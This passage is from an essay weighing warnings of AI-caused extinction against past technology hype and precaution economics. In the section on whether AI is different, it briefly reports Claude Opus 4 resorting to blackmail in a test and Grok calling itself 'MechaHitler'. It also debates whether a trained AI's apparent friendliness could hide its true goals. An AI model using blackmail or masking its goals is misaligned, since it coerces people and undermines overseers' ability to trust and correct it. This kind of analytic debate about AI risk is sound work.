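Landau-Taylor's examples also share a flaw with the three recoveries. He chose famous cases whose outcomes he already knew. Any list of past warnings of human extinction is bound to look reassuring, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

A run of disasters that didn't happen also doesn't refute someone who gave each one a small chance. If five independent disasters each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

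algon33, in *The doomers were right*, defends old warnings by listing some that came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee shops did breed revolutionaries. But these harms are tiny beside extinction, and picking out the successful warnings is no fairer than picking out the failures.

### Crying wolf

In 2025 critics questioned the track record of people warning about AI. After GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that events had in effect disproved the idea that human-level AI was imminent.

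Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Stuart Russell of Berkeley answered that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that if human-level AI were possible at any time in the next thirty years, a lot of people should be working on the problem. Most interviewees had moved their dates back slightly. They had a point, since a danger that arrives later than predicted is still a danger, and AI's progress in 2026 suggests that Krishnan spoke too soon.

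Other defenders argued that there had been few false alarms. One asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none that qualified. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the asker's followers were mostly sympathetic. People did point to strict rules that campaigners had proposed for models that now look harmless. Proposing a rule is different from predicting disaster without it, though newspaper readers may not notice the difference. Critics also often cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its model GPT-2, but the company was worried then about misinformation and similar misuse.

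Dates would make the charge easier to test. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like the present. One reply objected that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the likeliest period. Another defender of the warnings made a useful commitment, accepting that critics could fairly say the movement had cried wolf if AI able to overpower humanity hadn't appeared by about 2035. The 2028 test may never apply, because AI has already changed a great deal since 2025, but rapid progress tests only the forecast of capability, without settling whether AI will be dangerous.

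### "AI is different"

When sceptics compare AI with other technologies, people who fear it often answer that AI is different. They argue that societies have controlled dangerous people but never anything much cleverer than themselves, and that a clever enough machine would find a way round the shortages of equipment or electricity that have held back other industries. This answer could dismiss any comparison, because people can always imagine a machine powerful enough to be an exception.

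Barnett and colleagues have a similar complaint about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by that logic, a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies might be plotting to poison the office.

They are right that evidence has to count in both directions. If catching an AI in a plot would raise our estimate of the danger, then a long period of finding no plots must lower it at least slightly. How much it should fall depends on how a dangerous AI would behave while it was still weak and people were watching, which nobody knows. The comparison with a co-worker's cookies is also slightly unfair, because we know from long experience that co-workers very rarely poison people.

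Barnett and colleagues are less convincing about how AI has misbehaved so far. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are rare and human. But human faults would still be dangerous in a system more powerful than any government.

The claim that AI is different is reasonable when the difference has consequences people can check. For instance, AI can help develop its successors, and companies can measure how much this speeds up their research. It is much harder to test the claim that some future system will overcome every obstacle by means nobody can yet imagine.

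### Warnings as advertising

When a company calls its product terrifying, it also implies that the product is powerful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* calls such warnings "AI Panic Marketing", including Sam Altman's remark that the bad case would be "lights out for all of us".

The suspicion returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios reports that many people saw this as either a blunder or deliberate fearmongering, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

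A company trying to sell shares would be unlikely to admit that nobody knows how to control its product. When Thomas Edison used fear to sell electricity in the 1880s, he warned about a rival's system. The warnings about AI also predate the products. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recalls that in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Russell and Max Tegmark, questioned whether people could control superintelligent AI at all. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%.

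Sincere warnings can still be good for business. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the warnings' biggest effect has been to make AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, but a warning that a company would issue whether or not it was true is no evidence either way.

### Scientists outside machine learning

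Several people from other sciences have cited past hype when judging AI's dangers, mostly as a reason for doubt. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Jones draws on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who observed that extreme future scenarios distract from the problems a new technology is already causing. Jones adds that the meaning of human-level AI has changed. He thinks people ten years ago would have assumed it had motives of its own, whereas a definition now common in Silicon Valley requires only that it can do any economically productive work. That matters for the second step, because a machine could meet the newer definition without wanting anything.

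Ball's comparison with grey goo is another example. *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (Edesess, 2026) connects the rise of the "doomers" to four years of extraordinary hype. Marcus thinks that people who warned of imminent doom oversold generative AI, but he also fears that nobody will listen when truly general AI does arrive.

Nanotechnology is a better precedent for doubting promises than for doubting dangers. Nobody ever tested the grey goo warning, because nobody built the machines. The best objection to the machines came from chemistry. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a nanotechnology graduate, describes how the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to place single atoms, because they would be made of atoms too, and too sticky to let go. If Smalley was right, Drexler's machines could neither cure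 diseases nor consume the world. That kind of objection no longer works against AI's first step, at least in mathematics and programming, so a sceptic needs an objection to a later step.

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that many sceptics mistakenly dismiss the whole danger because they find it implausible that a superintelligent AI would go rogue. He thinks the basic problem is the power that such AI would give people, including the power to create other dangerous technologies more easily. Past hype does little to rebut this argument, because the argument assumes that the AI works.

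### Believing a risk and guarding against it

People often take precautions against things they don't expect to happen. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few passengers would find the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe very reassuring.

On average, a precaution is worth its cost when

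reduction in the chance of disaster × size of the loss > cost of the precaution.

Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam has a 4% chance of failing, and that a failure would cost $500 million. Reinforcing the dam would cost $4 million and halve the risk. That would prevent an average of $10 million in losses, which is more than the work costs. Then the council learns that the engineer has exaggerated before, and it cuts the estimate from 4% to 2%. The councillors are now 98% sure that the dam would hold unreinforced, but reinforcing it would still prevent an average of $5 million in losses. They should refuse only if they put the risk below 1.6%.

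Discounting a warning because of past hype can therefore change what people believe without changing what they should do. The decision depends just as much on how far the precaution reduces the risk. If reinforcement removed only a tenth of the risk, it would save $2 million on average, and the council should reject it even if it trusted the engineer completely.

Nobody knows the figures for AI nearly this well. A large enough loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, however tiny the probability, so a precaution needs some evidence that the probability isn't negligible. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* demands extraordinary evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares, which is reasonable when the proposal is, in effect, to outlaw much of AI's progress. Testing models before release would be a much smaller sacrifice, so it needs much less evidence.

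Delay can do harm too, as the slow gene therapy trial in Milan showed. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% might still support testing. Even if they put it at 20%, they might oppose a national ban that would only move the work to another country.
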